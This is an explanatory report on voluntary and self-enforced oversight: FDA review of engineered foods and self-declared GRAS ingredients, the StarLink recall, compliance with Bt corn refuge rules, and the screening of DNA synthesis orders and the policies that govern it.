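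A voluntary consultation usually starts while the developer is still testing the plant. Agency scientists discuss with the developer what could go wrong and which data would resolve those concerns. When the developer thinks it has enough data, it submits a summary of its safety and nutritional assessment. The summary identifies the inserted genes and their sources, describes the proteins they produce and how much of each ends up in the food, and explains why the developer considers the proteins neither toxic nor likely to cause allergies. It also compares the plant's nutrients and natural toxins with those of an ordinary variety.

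FDA scientists look for gaps in this material and can ask for more, but they do not run their own experiments on the plant. Once they are satisfied, the agency sends the company a letter and publishes it with a memo on the evidence. In the letter, the FDA restates the company's conclusion that its food is not materially different from comparable food on the market, adds that it has no further questions at the time, and reminds the company of its continuing legal duty to sell safe food. The FDA does not approve the product or declare that it has found the food safe, though a shopper who hears that a crop "passed" FDA review could easily think it does.

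### Why crop developers consulted anyway

By the early 2020s, developers had completed consultations with the FDA on more than 150 plant varieties. In 2001, the FDA believed that developers had consulted it about every engineered food on the US market. It still proposed in January of that year to require notice at least 120 days before sale. Engineering was allowing developers to move a wider range of genes into food, and the agency wanted to be sure it heard about products that raised difficult questions. It never issued a final rule. High participation weakened the case for a requirement, but it also meant that a requirement would have been a small burden for most developers.

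Makers of other ingredients could use a similar voluntary procedure but often did not, most likely because their products were less visible. Developers of engineered crops would have found it hard to skip their voluntary consultation unnoticed, because they usually had to deal with the Department of Agriculture before planting a field trial, so officials and competitors could learn of a new crop years before harvest. Large seed companies also sold into export markets whose governments required safety data anyway, and grain traders had little reason to buy a crop that might get a shipment rejected. A manufacturer adding a new powder to a snack bar faces none of these pressures.

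In 2020 the Department of Agriculture loosened one of those procedures. Its older regulations applied mainly to plants that developers had made using genetic material from a plant pest, such as the soil bacterium that many laboratories use to carry genes into plant cells. The new rule exempted plants with certain single changes that conventional breeding could also achieve: deleting a stretch of DNA, swapping one DNA letter for another, or adding a gene already found in the plant's breeding pool. It also exempted new plants with the same combination of species, trait and mechanism as one the department had already reviewed. Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified, and asking the department for a letter of confirmation was optional.

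A reasonable argument for the exemptions is that if a breeder could produce the same plant by crossing and sell it without permission, regulating the edited version penalises a technique without reducing risk. The argument against them is that a small change in DNA can have a large effect on a plant, and that a developer eager to reach the market is poorly placed to judge its own plant.

Farm and environmental groups sued. On 2 December 2024 James Donato, a federal judge in California, held that the department had not adequately justified the rule, and annulled it. This restored the pre-2020 regulations, with their permits and notifications for field trials and a petition process for releasing a plant from regulation. These are not always stricter than the 2020 rule. A gene-edited plant that contains no material from a plant pest can fall outside them altogether, and before 2020 developers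 could also choose whether to ask the department for confirmation. Developers can therefore still judge for themselves whether some plants are regulated, even though the 2020 exemptions are gone. The department could bring back similar exemptions in a better-argued rule, because the judge objected to how it had justified its choices.

### The attempt to end secret findings

The FDA is again considering compulsory notice for food ingredients. In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the agency to explore how to "eliminate the self-affirmed GRAS pathway", as quoted in *Trump Administration’s First Unified Agenda Lists FDA Proposal to Overhaul GRAS Regulations*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe. The rule the FDA proposed on 11 August 2026 would do less. Companies would have to report their safety findings to the FDA, but they could still judge safety themselves and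 start selling before the agency replied.

Henderson (2026), in *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply*, reports that the FDA had filed more than 1,200 GRAS notices for human food by March 2025. The agency still did not know how many ingredients companies had judged safe without notifying it. It cited a 2011 estimate of about 1,000.

Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes how the proposed rule would work. For a new ingredient, a company would submit its full reasoning for why the ingredient is safe, and the FDA would normally have 180 days to evaluate it after accepting the notice. For an ingredient already on sale, a company could submit a simpler form that states what the substance is and how companies use it, without explaining why it is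 safe. The FDA would publish a list of these entries without checking them first.

The penalty for failing to report is the weakest part. The FDA says it would consider the failure when choosing which substances to investigate, but does not claim that it would make a food illegal. A company that did not report would thus risk only a higher priority for investigation, and officials might not know its ingredient existed. Brian Ronholm of the consumer organisation Consumer Reports told Henderson that the lack of real enforcement could preserve the status quo.

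The FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that only Congress could require a review of every new ingredient (Perrone, 2026, *FDA’s new additive list isn’t a ban — and won’t be checked*). Susan Mayne, a former head of the FDA's food programme, called the proposal "a reasonable first step" but expected most self-declared ingredients to remain unreviewed. Food companies say their internal reviews are as rigorous as the government's. A public list would at least let outsiders test that claim on individual ingredients.

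The rule remains a proposal. Comments were due by 9 December 2026, but the FDA extended the deadline because food manufacturers wanted more time (Beach 2026, *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule*). If the agency finalises the rule unchanged, full notices will become compulsory only 18 months after it takes effect. AGG, another law firm, expects a significant court challenge (*Self-GRAS No More?*).

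The draft rule has already helped to stop a state law. New York's legislature passed a bill, unanimously in the senate, that would have made companies disclose their unreported findings and the supporting science to a state agency, which would publish them. It would also have banned three additives. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026, citing the cost and arguing that the federal government was "beginning to take important steps" towards the same goals, according to the Post Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026). Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes reduce support for stricter rules, and a modest government proposal gave Hochul a similar reason to reject one.

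The proposal could also tighten oversight of crops. It exempts foods from the notice requirement if they have gone through the FDA's voluntary consultation on new plant varieties. A developer that skipped the consultation and relied on its own GRAS finding would apparently have to notify the agency. That would achieve part of what the FDA attempted in 2001.

### What the absence of harm is worth

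Nobody has confirmed an illness caused by eating a genetically engineered food that went through the FDA's consultation. The National Academies report *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten such foods since the 1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and western Europe, where people ate far less of them. It found no pattern linking these foods to cancer, diabetes, allergies or several other conditions. Investigators also did not confirm any allergic reactions to StarLink, a corn cleared only for animal feed that got into human food in 2000.

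Comparisons between countries are crude and could miss a small effect. But the crops in question are few and well documented, people have eaten them in an enormous number of meals, and researchers have tested many of them on animals. The clean record is therefore good evidence that these foods are safe. As with recombinant DNA, it is much weaker evidence about voluntary oversight, because developers almost always behaved as if consultation were compulsory.

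For an unreported ingredient, the same lack of reported harm is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose one million people eat it, 1% of adults develop some common disease each year, and the ingredient raises that risk by a twentieth for those who eat it. It then causes 500 extra cases a year. Among 250 million adults there would be about 2.5 million cases anyway, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 1,600, so researchers would not notice the extra 500. If they knew which million people had eaten the ingredient, they would expect 10,000 cases among them and find 10,500, a much larger difference than the 100 or so that chance would typically produce. Without compulsory notice, researchers would not know to look for these people, though notice alone would not identify them.

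In 2022 hundreds of people reported falling ill, some with liver damage, after eating a frozen lentil dish. The company that sold it traced the problem to tara flour, an ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. People noticed because the illness was sudden and followed one product. The FDA later concluded that tara flour was not generally recognized as safe (GRAS). According to Covington, the agency now cites this case and others, including caffeinated alcoholic drinks, to show why it needs advance notice.

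Partially hydrogenated oils caused harm slowly. Manufacturers used them for decades as ingredients "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), but their trans fats raised the risk of heart disease, which is so common that many additional cases could go unnoticed. The FDA did not withdraw the oils' GRAS status until 2015, although their use had never been secret.

A developer's own checks can work when it knows how to test for the danger. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil-nut gene into soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Brazil nuts were known to cause allergies, so the company had the beans tested against blood serum from nine people with the allergy. Serum from eight reacted to the new protein, and Pioneer abandoned the project before selling any beans. It had strong reasons to look, since an allergic reaction can be immediate, severe and easy to trace to its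 source. A company has much less reason to look for a slow harm that nobody could trace to its ingredient.

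## Seed companies enforcing planting rules on farmers

Some of the risk from an engineered crop depends on what farmers do after they buy the seed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees crops that make their own insecticide, faced this problem with Bt corn. This corn carries genes from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium whose proteins kill certain insects. EPA approved it on conditions that only farmers could meet, and made the seed companies responsible for getting the farmers, who were their own customers, to comply.

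### Animal feed in taco shells

StarLink was a Bt corn that produced a protein called Cry9C. Like many food allergens, the protein withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestive fluid. EPA could not tell whether people would react to it, so in 1998 it approved StarLink for domestic animal feed and industrial uses such as ethanol, but not for food. EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink® Corn* (2008) says the approval came with specific requirements to keep the grain out of the human food supply. The requirements applied to the developer, AgrEvo, and later to Aventis, which absorbed AgrEvo.

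The main safeguard was a contract. *StarLink™ Corn Controversy* (Segarra and Rawson, 2001) quotes the agreement for the 2000 season, in which the farmer promised to send the harvest only to feed or industrial buyers and keep it out of exports. The same applied to any other corn within 660 feet, because StarLink pollen could drift into it. But StarLink kernels look like any other yellow corn, and grain elevators pool the harvests of many farms. IATP, a farm-policy group critical of the technology, adds in *Unapproved GMO Corn Enters US Food Supply* that many farmers had not been properly informed of the restrictions.

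Genetically Engineered Food Alert, a coalition of biotechnology opponents, discovered the leak by ordering tests on Kraft taco shells from grocery stores in Washington, D.C. The *Washington Post* reported on 18 September 2000 that the shells contained StarLink DNA. This type of test can find one StarLink kernel in 100,000. Kraft confirmed the result and recalled the shells four days later, and by November the FDA was recalling more than 300 corn products. Aventis could still locate most of the 2000 crop, but it had lost track of the 1999 crop, which farmers had grown on almost 250,000 acres.

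Aventis stopped selling the seed, gave up its registration and agreed to buy the whole 2000 crop at 25 cents a bushel above the market price of about $2. Early estimates put the cost of the purchase at $60 million to $100 million. Farmers, grain elevators and food processors also lost money, and *Anti-borer corn seed still has a few bugs*, a brief report in a business magazine, said the bill for Aventis's parent company could reach $1 billion. StarLink had brought in less than $1 million in revenue.

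StarLink never occupied more than 0.43% of US corn land. Growers who had never planted it suffered anyway, because Japan, which bought 30% of US corn exports, did not allow StarLink for any use. Japanese purchases fell late in 2000, until the US and Japanese governments agreed on a testing scheme that Japanese inspectors would monitor.

A company that foresaw a bill of this size would have supervised its growers closely or not sold the seed. The potential liability gave Aventis a strong reason to be careful, but the company does not seem to have understood how easily the grain could escape. Johnson blamed Aventis in *Statement by Stephen Johnson EPA Deputy Assistant Administrator for Pesticides*, saying that its responsibility for keeping the corn in animal feed "clearly was not met." EPA also decided not to approve another engineered crop for feed alone.

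The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) examined 51 reports of possible reactions to the corn, all made after the news broke, according to *Clinical and laboratory investigation of allergy to genetically modified foods*. CDC's *Investigation of Human Health Effects Associated with Potential Exposure to Genetically Modified Corn* describes how the agency sent questionnaires to people whose symptoms fitted an allergy and collected their medical records. An FDA laboratory tested blood samples for antibodies to Cry9C and found no evidence that the protein had caused the reactions.

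The test reliably detected antibodies to peanut, grass and cat in control samples, but it could not be checked on human blood known to react to Cry9C because nobody had any. People can also have food allergies without detectable antibodies, so CDC could not completely rule out a connection. An expert panel advising EPA judged it moderately likely that Cry9C was a potential allergen, but thought people were eating too little of it for allergic reactions to be probable.

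Farmers grew StarLink for three seasons, and the clean-up took more than twice as long. By 2008 grain handlers had run over four million tests on more than four billion bushels of corn. EPA then concluded that mills could stop testing because so little Cry9C remained in food.

### How a field of ordinary corn slows resistance

EPA's other planting rule was meant to keep Bt corn effective. Insects can evolve resistance to Bt proteins, and if they do, farmers may return to more harmful insecticides. Organic growers, who spray Bt bacteria on their crops, could lose one of their few options for controlling insects. EPA therefore required each farmer to plant a "refuge" of corn without the Bt gene. In the main corn-growing states, the refuge had to equal 20% of the farmer's corn and lie in or near the Bt field. In cotton-growing areas, it generally had to equal 50%.

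A simple calculation shows why this helps. An insect inherits two copies of each gene. Suppose one copy in a thousand of a particular gene gives resistance, and only insects with two such copies can survive on Bt corn. Among 10 million larvae, about 10 have two resistant copies. If every field is Bt corn, only those 10 survive. They mate with each other, and the whole next generation is resistant.

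If a fifth of the corn is refuge instead, about 8 resistant insects survive on the Bt corn, while 2 million insects, nearly all susceptible, survive on the refuge. The 8 will almost certainly mate with insects from the refuge, so their offspring inherit just one resistant copy each and die if they feed on Bt corn. The share of resistant copies rises from 0.1% to 0.1004% in one generation and takes about 250 generations to pass one half.

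Resistance spreads much faster if the corn produces too little toxin. Suppose half the insects with a single resistant copy survive on it. With the same 20% refuge, the share of resistant copies triples in the first generation and passes one half after seven generations. With a 5% refuge, it rises tenfold in the first generation. AgWeb's *Western Corn Rootworm* explains that Bt corn gives a high dose to corn borers, caterpillars that tunnel into the plant, but generally a lower dose to corn rootworms, beetles whose larvae eat the roots. Some rootworms with one resistant copy can therefore survive and breed.

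Farmers pay for the refuge themselves. Insects can damage it freely, and Focus on Agriculture's *Planting Time and "Compliance" with Bt Corn Refuge Rules* (2016) notes that growers also have to clean out and refill their planters during the busiest weeks of spring. The benefit spreads to everyone nearby because the insects fly. Suppose a farmer saves $30 an acre by skipping a 200-acre refuge, or $6,000, but this makes resistance arrive sooner and costs a district of 100 similar farms $50,000 in total. The farmer's own share is only $500. Farmers who skip the refuge are also free-riding, and they use up the insects' vulnerability to the toxin.

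Selfishness may not be the whole explanation. A study of rootworm-resistant corn in ten states, published in *Science* in 2025, found that many farmers planted more of it than was good even for their own profits, especially in the eastern Corn Belt. Beckwith's *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt* reports the study's estimate that overuse had cost US farmers $1.6 billion. David Hennessy, an economist who worked on the study, said in Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) that simply encouraging farmers to compare their own costs and benefits might help.

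### Surveys, farm visits and three revocations

EPA required the companies to sign a contract with every buyer of Bt corn, teach farmers the refuge rules and measure compliance. From 2002 they also had to visit farms. The companies reported the results to EPA jointly each year. This was a form of required self-regulation in which the regulated companies supervised farmers as well as answering to EPA themselves.

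The seed companies measured compliance in two ways. An outside firm surveyed growers anonymously, by telephone until 2006 and online from 2007. Company employees and seed dealers also visited farms chosen from customer lists. If they found a "significant" violation, they returned the next year, and a farmer still in significant violation could lose access to Bt seed for the third season.

Jaffe (2009), in *Complacency on the Farm*, published the results for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that had obtained the reports through a freedom-of-information request. From 2003 to 2005, more than 90% of surveyed growers had complied with each requirement. The figures then fell:

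| Pest that the corn resists | Refuge large enough, survey, 2006 and 2008 | Refuge close enough, survey, 2006 and 2008 | Both requirements met, farm visits, 2006 and 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn borers | 89%, 78% | 96%, 88% | 96%, 86% |
| Rootworms | 89%, 74% | 82%, 63% | 95%, 85% |
| Both | 78%, 72% | 92%, 66% | 90%, 86% |

The switch to an internet survey may explain part of the decline, as the companies acknowledged. Some samples were also small, with only 103 growers of rootworm corn in 2008. But the farm visits show a decline too, so at least some of it was probably real.

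Growers admitted to more violations in an anonymous survey than company representatives found in person. The companies did not disclose how they chose which farms to visit, and Jaffe suspected that their representatives gave customers the benefit of the doubt. Earlier government data had also given reason to question the industry's figures. *Planting Trouble Update* (Jaffe 2003) cited Department of Agriculture figures showing that 19% of Bt corn farms in Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska had too small a refuge and 13% had none. The industry's national telephone survey for 2003 found that only 8% of growers had too small a refuge.

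Jaffe estimated that farmers broke the rules on 13 million acres in 2008, almost 15% of the US corn area, up from 2.3 million in 2005. The estimate multiplies the total area of Bt corn by the share of farmers in violation, so it will be too high if violators tend to have small farms. The 2003 figures suggest they do, since 23% of small farms had no refuge that year. The growth is still worrying because Bt varieties rose from 35% to 57% of US corn acres between 2005 and 2008, so farmers who skipped the refuge had less ordinary corn nearby to supply susceptible insects.

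Company representatives recorded 541 significant violations from 2003 to 2007, but only three farmers lost access to seed. GlobeNewswire's *Corn Growers Successfully Adhering to Stewardship Standards* (2007), an industry announcement, presented these first revocations as proof that the programme worked. According to the companies, every other farmer had corrected the problem by the following year. But a farmer could easily avoid losing access to seed by skipping the refuge until a visit, then complying the next year, when the inspectors were sure to return.

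The companies also had mixed motives. They wanted Bt corn to stay effective so they could keep selling it. But a company that cut off a farmer for breaking the planting rules lost a sale immediately, while any delay in pest resistance would be tiny and would also benefit its competitors.

Jaffe urged EPA not to renew the registrations, which were due to expire in September 2010, until compliance improved. The agency nevertheless extended 18 of them, as EPA's *Biopesticides Registration Action Document* (2010) records, but it tightened the programme. ISAAA's *Improving Bt Corn Refuge Compliance* (2011) reports that independent assessors would carry out the farm visits from the 2011 season. The companies also made the obvious improvement of using purchase records, which they had held all along, to identify farmers who had bought too little refuge seed. The share of growers with no refuge fell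 from 16% in 2011 to under 10% in 2012, according to Ag Proud's *Report shows increased refuge compliance in 2012*.

### Resistant beetles in Iowa

The biotechnology industry's trade association responded to Jaffe's report the day it came out. BIO (2009) conceded that compliance had "declined somewhat" but said the programme was working and that there was "no evidence of insect resistance developing." Entomologists at Iowa State University had already collected, but not yet tested, beetles that turned out to be resistant.

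Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues (2011), in *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, compared rootworms from four Iowa fields where Bt corn had suffered severe damage with rootworms from five other fields. They caught adult beetles in late summer 2009, put larvae hatched from their eggs on potted corn plants, and counted the survivors after 17 days. After correcting for deaths on ordinary corn, they found that 52% of larvae from the damaged fields survived on corn with the Bt protein Cry3Bb1, compared with 17% from the other fields. A different Bt protein still killed both groups equally well.

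This was the first time a beetle had evolved resistance to a Bt crop in the field, only six years after rootworm corn went on sale. All four damaged fields had grown corn with the same protein for at least three consecutive years, and rootworm survival was higher where farmers had used it for longer. But the researchers did not ask farmers about their refuges, so the study cannot show that breaking the planting rules caused the resistance. With a toxin dose this low, a 20% refuge might have been too small even if every farmer had planted one.

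Evidence that refuges work comes mainly from comparisons between countries. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) sets out some of these for cotton. In India, where refuges were scarce, the pink bollworm became resistant to cotton with two Bt proteins in less than ten years. The same pest never became resistant in the United States, where farmers planted refuges for the first decade and then eradicated the pest with the help of sterile moths. In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common. Farming differs between these countries in other ways, but the reversal in China is hard to explain without refuges.

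Tabashnik counts a case of "practical resistance" when more than half of the insects in a population are resistant and the crop works less well in the field. Each case is one pest's response to one Bt protein in one country. By 2022 there were 30 cases in seven countries, and *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (2025) reports at least 31.

### Refuge seed in the bag

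Seed companies eventually made most of the policing unnecessary by mixing ordinary seed into the bag with the Bt seed, so that anyone who planted the bag planted a refuge. Farmers no longer had to set aside a separate block or clean out their planters, and inspectors had nothing to check. The share of growers planting only mixed seed rose from 18% in 2013 to 47% in 2014, and another 27% used it on part of their land (Oklahoma Farm Report, 2015).

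Scientists objected that larvae can crawl between plants in a mixed field but seldom crawl between separate fields. A susceptible larva that hatches on an ordinary plant may move to a Bt plant and die, so the refuge produces fewer mates for resistant insects. A larva with one copy of a resistance gene may take a few bites of a Bt plant, then move to an ordinary one and survive because it has not eaten a lethal dose.

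Another problem is that ordinary plants standing among Bt plants receive Bt pollen, and some of their kernels then contain the toxin. This matters most for insects that feed on the ears, such as the corn earworm, which also attacks cotton. In 2016, farmers in the cotton-growing South who planted Bt corn still had to provide a separate refuge of 20% to 50%.

Experts also disagreed with industry about how much refuge seed to put in the bag. Pioneer proposed as little as 2%. EPA's scientific advisers concluded in May 2009 that this was not scientifically justified, though they supported a mixture with 20%. In the low-dose example above, a 2% refuge would let the share of resistant copies rise 24-fold in one generation. Shrinking the refuge can even do more harm than widespread cheating. If a quarter of farmers plant no refuge and the rest plant 20%, the district still has 15% ordinary corn on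 average, three times as much as if everyone planted a 5% mixture. But the cheaters' own fields would have no protection, and resistance could begin there.

The companies' case for smaller refuges rested on "pyramids", varieties with two or more toxins against the same pest. An insect that survives one toxin should die from the other, but this works poorly once the pest is resistant to one of them. Rootworms have now evolved resistance to all four Bt toxins used against them. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* analysed field studies from 2005 to 2023 and found that this resistance also weakened newer pyramids that add a trait that uses RNA to interfere with the rootworm's genes. The study recommended planting more corn without rootworm traits and rotating crops.

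## Gene synthesis companies screening their own orders

Companies that make DNA to order try to keep dangerous products from reaching the wrong customers, whereas seed companies tried to control what farmers did with a product after the sale. A customer sends a sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, and the company makes the molecule chemically and ships it. Some firms mainly sell short single strands called oligonucleotides, while others sell whole genes. Other manufacturers sell benchtop machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves.

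Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests, among other things. But DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall (2017), in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited*, warn that a malicious person could use it to obtain a pathogen without access to a sample. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and one of them said they meant it as a warning. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, begin their history of American screening with that experiment. Some experts think the danger is smaller than it looks, because making a working virus takes practical skill that a novice cannot learn from published sequences, and because there are other ways to obtain a pathogen.

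To screen an order, a company uses software to compare the requested DNA with lists of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is. If either check raises a doubt, a trained person examines the order, may ask the customer what it is for, and decides whether to fill it. The software raises many false alarms, so this review takes a lot of expert time.

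### The standards contest of 2009

Companies began screening orders although no law required it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American firm Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test a program that compared orders with the genetic sequences of federally controlled pathogens and toxins. The program did not require the firm to send customers' confidential sequences to an outside database.

A badly drafted law gave the industry a reason to organise. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in smallpox vaccine, and companies feared that an innocent-looking order could involve them in a felony. In 2006 Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium to harmonise their security practices and to lobby for better rules before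 anything went wrong. The group worked with the FBI on a procedure for reporting suspicious orders, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. A 2006 investigation by *The Guardian* found that many suppliers screened their orders only some of the time or not at all.

Five German firms had meanwhile formed their own association and were drafting a code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare each order with a public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert would then judge the closest match. In the summer of 2009, a few months before the code was due, two of the world's largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a cheaper method. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war." Under the two companies' proposal, software would check orders against a preselected list without human analysis, which would have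 been faster but less thorough.

Critics said that the cheaper standard was less effective than the screening many firms already did, and its proponents had withdrawn it by September. On 19 November GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its Harmonized Screening Protocol closely resembled the German code and required a human expert to review any order that might contain pathogen or toxin genes.

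Loke reports that large pharmaceutical companies were pressing their suppliers to screen both orders and customers. These buyers had reputations to protect and bought enough DNA to influence suppliers, which gave suppliers a reason to adopt the stronger standard even though price competition might have favoured the weaker one. A federal working group had also been considering screening since 2007, and it published draft guidance eight days after the Consortium's launch. The founders could therefore expect a strong protocol to please their best customers and influence the official guidance.

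Under the protocol, members ask customers for their institution and contact details and check their names against government lists. They compare orders with public databases and with a shared database of regulated pathogens, which the Consortium was still compiling in 2009. A reviewer then accepts the order, accepts it after further checks on the customer, or refuses it. Members keep the records for eight years. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* notes that members may supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research."

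The Consortium requires much more of its members than it checks. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a company must show when it joins that it can screen orders, but it does not have to pass another test. A firm could therefore cut spending on expert reviewers after joining and remain a member.

### Most of the capacity, few of the companies

The five companies that founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium claimed in their launch announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, to represent about 80% of worldwide gene synthesis capacity. Membership had grown to 23 by 2022. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, credits the Consortium with the majority of world capacity. The members include large Chinese suppliers such as BGI, although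 China has no national screening policy.

However, only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Many are in low- and middle-income countries whose governments have never taken up the issue, so the lack of visible screening doesn't necessarily mean that these companies object to it.

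A code that covers most of an industry's output is usually a success, but here the number of companies matters more, because a customer turned away by one supplier can try another, and a single harmful order could be enough. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, accordingly sets a target of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030.

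They also want to keep bad actors from working out which suppliers might let an order through. That rules out a public record of each company's progress, like the one the US communications regulator kept for phone companies, because it would show which DNA suppliers have poor screening. Outsiders therefore have to rely on a tester that can examine companies and keep the detailed results confidential.

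### From guidance to conditions on buyers

A US government advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards in December 2006, along with a rule that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that followed them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which they could update more easily as the science changed and which needed no new regulatory system.

The Department of Health and Human Services issued the guidance in October 2010. It covered double-stranded DNA, the form of most gene-length products, and concentrated on organisms already under legal control. The department declined to widen the list because nobody could yet reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it was dangerous. Some people in the industry complained that the guidance was weaker than what companies were already doing, and Loke also judged it weaker than either private standard. In 2015 the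 J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that companies widely complied. It still thought a condition on federal grants would give companies a strong incentive to comply, because grantees and contractors made up so much of the American market.

Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) replaced earlier guidance that had not kept up with the technology, and cites the spread of benchtop machines among the reasons for the change. The new guidance also covered RNA, single-stranded DNA, shorter sequences and the responsibilities of buyers, but it was still voluntary.

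That same month, October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence that finally called for the condition on grants. Officials worried that AI would make it easier to misuse biology. The White House published the resulting framework in 2024. It required federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed its rules, and a supplier could qualify by stating that it followed them. Two federal agencies were supposed to develop technical standards and tests, but neither had done so when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

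The framework's first requirements were due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, with stronger enforcement, but they took 18 months. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It relies much less on suppliers' own assurances because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will do much of the checking.

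| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Use of a screening system that NIST has verified, plus NIST tests of suppliers |
| Sequences of concern | Companies compile their own lists | NIST maintains a common list |
| Benchtop machines | The manufacturer checks the buyer | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised |
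| Suspicious orders | The supplier reports them | The screening system also reports flagged orders directly to the authorities |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |

The 2026 policy relies on federal funding for enforcement, as did the NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar. A researcher who buys from an uncertified supplier can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have good reason to check where their scientists buy DNA, and suppliers who want their business have to pass NIST's tests, wherever they are based. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign companies also have a strong incentive to comply.

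The rule does not cover customers without federal funding. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no such funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Trump's 2025 order had aimed to bring this research under screening, but the new policy only encourages suppliers to treat all orders alike.

The checking also depends on money that NIST may not get. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes several American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time and no certainty of funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for machines apply only to new machines. She also regarded screening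 as one defence among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

In October 2024 the UK government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users, similar to the American guidance of 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027. If it passes with these provisions, the EU will have a market-wide screening requirement, which the United States still lacks.

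### Why leading firms want a law

Companies that screen carefully have a commercial reason to want every competitor under the same rules. Expert review costs about as much for a cheap order as for an expensive one, and the price of DNA has fallen steeply. Suppose a company fills 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and an expert earning $100 an hour spends two hours on each flagged order. Review then costs $200,000 a year, which is 1% of revenue at $200 an order and 4% at $50. If the company would make a 5% profit without review at the lower price, review takes four-fifths of that profit. A competitor that skips review could charge 4% less and earn just as much.

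These figures are invented, but companies described the same cost pressure to the government in 2020. Epstein and colleagues report that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making oligonucleotides, because expert staff stayed expensive while synthesis got cheaper. Screening reduces a company's risk of supplying an attacker and facing the consequences. But few customers are attackers, and a small supplier would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from an epidemic, so its managers may see the savings from skipping review as more real than the risk.

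The preamble to the 2026 policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. According to NTI, major American synthesis companies have endorsed screening legislation for the whole US market. Mehta and Hopkins name Twist and Ginkgo among the supporters of earlier screening bills. Researchers, security specialists and former White House officials also called for such legislation in GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026).

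Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a gene synthesis screening bill in January 2026. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* explains that it would require every company that sells to US customers to screen orders, backed by audits and adversarial tests. A House bill on screening followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and NTI is already asking for a combined version early in the next session.

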